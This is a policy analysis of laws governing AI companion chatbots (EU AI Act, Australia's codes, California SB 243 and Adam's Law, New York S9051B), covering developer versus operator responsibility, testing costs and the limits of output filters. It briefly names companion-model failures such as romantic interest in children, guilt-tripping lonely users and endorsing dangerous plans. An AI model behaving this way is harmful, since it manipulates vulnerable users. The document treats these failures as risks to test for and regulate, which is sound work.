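Most of the relevant laws are very new, and several start within weeks.

| Law | Who has to comply | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: model documentation | Original developer, and anyone who modifies a model very heavily | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
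| EU AI Act: telling users they are talking to AI | Company offering the chatbot | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: ban on systems that create child abuse material or non-consensual intimate material | Company offering the system, among others | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes | Companion service | Mostly in force since 9 March 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Operator of the companion service | In force since 1 January 2026 |
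| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Operator | Starts 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July |
| New York S9051B | Company providing the companion | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act treats the developer of a general-purpose model separately from the company that builds a product on it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must publish a summary of the model's training content, and must give companies that build on the model information about its limits and where its data came from. Companion companies may not receive much of this. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the second requirement unless the model is among the most powerful, and a developer that released a model in the EU before 2 August 2025, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, has until August 2027 to comply.

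Under Commission guidelines, which do not bind the courts, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes responsible as a model developer only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Even then, it has to document only its changes. For the same model, computing power is roughly proportional to the amount of training text, so if the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. Chai's four billion messages, at an assumed 50 tokens each, would be 200 billion tokens, or 4% of the threshold. A typical companion company is therefore far below it. Cursor would be well above it, because its own training of Composer 2 used more computing power than the Kimi base.

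Below that level, the company is responsible for the product instead, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. Its duties include telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, an example Cooley gives.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, summarised by Abreu Advogados, introduced the new ban. It covers systems meant to produce the prohibited material. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, it also covers systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken adequate safety measures. The ban mainly concerns companions that generate images, since EU law defines child abuse material largely in visual terms. Their developers now take a legal risk if they choose an image model of unknown origin and add no safeguards.

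**Australia.** The codes require companion services to provide crisis information and either prevent sexually explicit content or use appropriate age checks. When it published its findings, eSafety warned that ignoring a direction to comply can bring a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. It holds companies responsible for filtering the inputs and outputs of the models they use, even if someone else built them. After eSafety issued its notices, Chub AI withdrew from Australia and Character.AI removed chat for under-18s there.

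California's SB 243 applies to whoever makes a companion platform available to users, and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads this as including companies that deploy a chatbot someone else built. Every operator must have a published protocol for conversations about suicide. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), SB 243's sexual-content rule covers explicit images and statements that a known minor should engage in sexual conduct, so it may leave out much written role-play. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

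Adam's Law goes much further. It requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot expressing romantic interest in a child (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). It also limits the use of children's personal information so tightly that it seems to largely rule out training on their chats. From July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks before releasing a new or "substantially modified" chatbot, meaning one whose functionality or performance has materially changed. Replacing the starting model would almost certainly qualify, so the law would require these services to retest. Penalties for an intentional violation reach $15,000 per affected child.

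Adam's Law removes SB 243's rules for known minors, apparently from January, but most of its own protections don't begin until July. Companies should keep SB 243's safeguards in place until then.

Most of this would not apply to the adult-only service in the example. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that an operator that identifies and excludes children only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Asking users to declare their own age is unlikely to be enough. The service would still need the suicide protocol that SB 243 requires.

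New York's law bans a dozen "unsafe" companion features for under-18s. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the state attorney general can sue, and that penalties could include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. Oregon and Washington have companion laws that also take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, both go significantly further than SB 243.

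### Upstream or downstream responsibility

There is a strong case for holding original developers partly responsible, because only they control pre-training. SafeLM's resistance to erosion came largely from choices made at that stage, which a companion company starting from a finished model can't make. A safer starting model also improves every product built on it. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that companies that license a chatbot may know little about its design and still face lawsuits over it.

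There is a stronger case for holding the companion company responsible than the base model's developer. The company chooses the starting model, decides whether to reward flirtation, writes or approves the characters, and is the only party that can check whether a user is a child. A developer that has released its weights cannot see any of this or recall the model. Models derived from a single Llama assistant ranged from much less safe than the original to somewhat safer, so the original's developer could not have predicted how any one of them would behave.

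The fairest division makes the companion company responsible for how the product behaves, and the original developer responsible for providing accurate documents and disclosing known weaknesses. Current law roughly follows this division, but it exempts the developers of many open models from providing the documents that companion companies most need. Extending the documentation duty to cover test results on sexual content and under-18 users would help, and it would add little work for large developers because they often run such tests already.

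A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model and posts it is harder to regulate, because they fall below the EU threshold and don't operate a companion service. Nobody else is likely to take responsibility for that fine-tuning, so a company that builds on a community model becomes responsible for the hobbyist's choices as well as its own. Unless the community model is clearly better, the company should start from the documented parent model.

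### Can small companies afford it?

The American Innovators Network argued that Adam's Law would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The version the network opposed required annual independent audits. The final law requires audits every two years and exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from them until 2032, but these companies must still complete the risk assessment.

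Much of the testing is cheap. Suppose a company runs 3,000 simulated chats of seven turns, with one model playing the user and another the character, for a total of 42,000 replies. If each reply uses 2,000 tokens and a judge model reads 3,000 tokens per chat, the test uses 93 million tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million, that costs $93. Having a person check 300 of the judge's decisions, at five minutes each, takes 25 hours and will usually cost more than running the models.

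OpenAI has published teen-safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that companies can download for free, so a small team doesn't have to write its own definitions of harmful content from scratch.

The more scientific parts of an audit require extra fine-tuning runs. Each control model needs its own run, and a full comparison of two starting models and two datasets needs four in total. A small company can skip this work if it only needs to know whether its product is safe enough to release, and return to it if a failure has no obvious cause.

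Staff time is a constraint for a company as small as Nomi. eSafety considers red-teaming every model best practice, but accepts that some companies lack the skills, budget or staff to do it. Such a company can reduce the work by running fewer models. A service that lacks the resources to test its only chat model should not offer that model for intimate conversation.

### Do output filters make lineage irrelevant?

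A company might argue, with some truth, that a good filter catches harmful replies wherever they come from. For explicit text, a good filter may do more than a better base model, and the company can improve it in days without retraining anything.

But a filter only reduces the rate at which the model fails. If a share p of the model's replies is harmful and the filter catches a share c of them, users see

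p(1 − c).

If a filter catches 95% of harmful replies, a model that produces them 1% of the time will expose users to harm in 0.05% of replies, and a model that produces them 10% of the time will do so in 0.5%. Users of the second model still see harmful replies ten times as often. To match the first model's rate, the company would need a filter that catches 99.5% of the second model's harmful replies.

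With the worse model, the filter would block nearly one reply in ten. Users would complain, which would give the company a commercial reason to loosen the filter.

The formula also assumes that the filter catches the same share of both models' failures. It may catch a smaller share from a model whose harmful text is subtle or polished than from one whose text is cruder. Filters built to find explicit text will also miss a reply that makes a lonely user feel guilty for leaving, or one that warmly agrees with a dangerous plan. These failures depend on how the model tends to treat people, which also differs between starting models.
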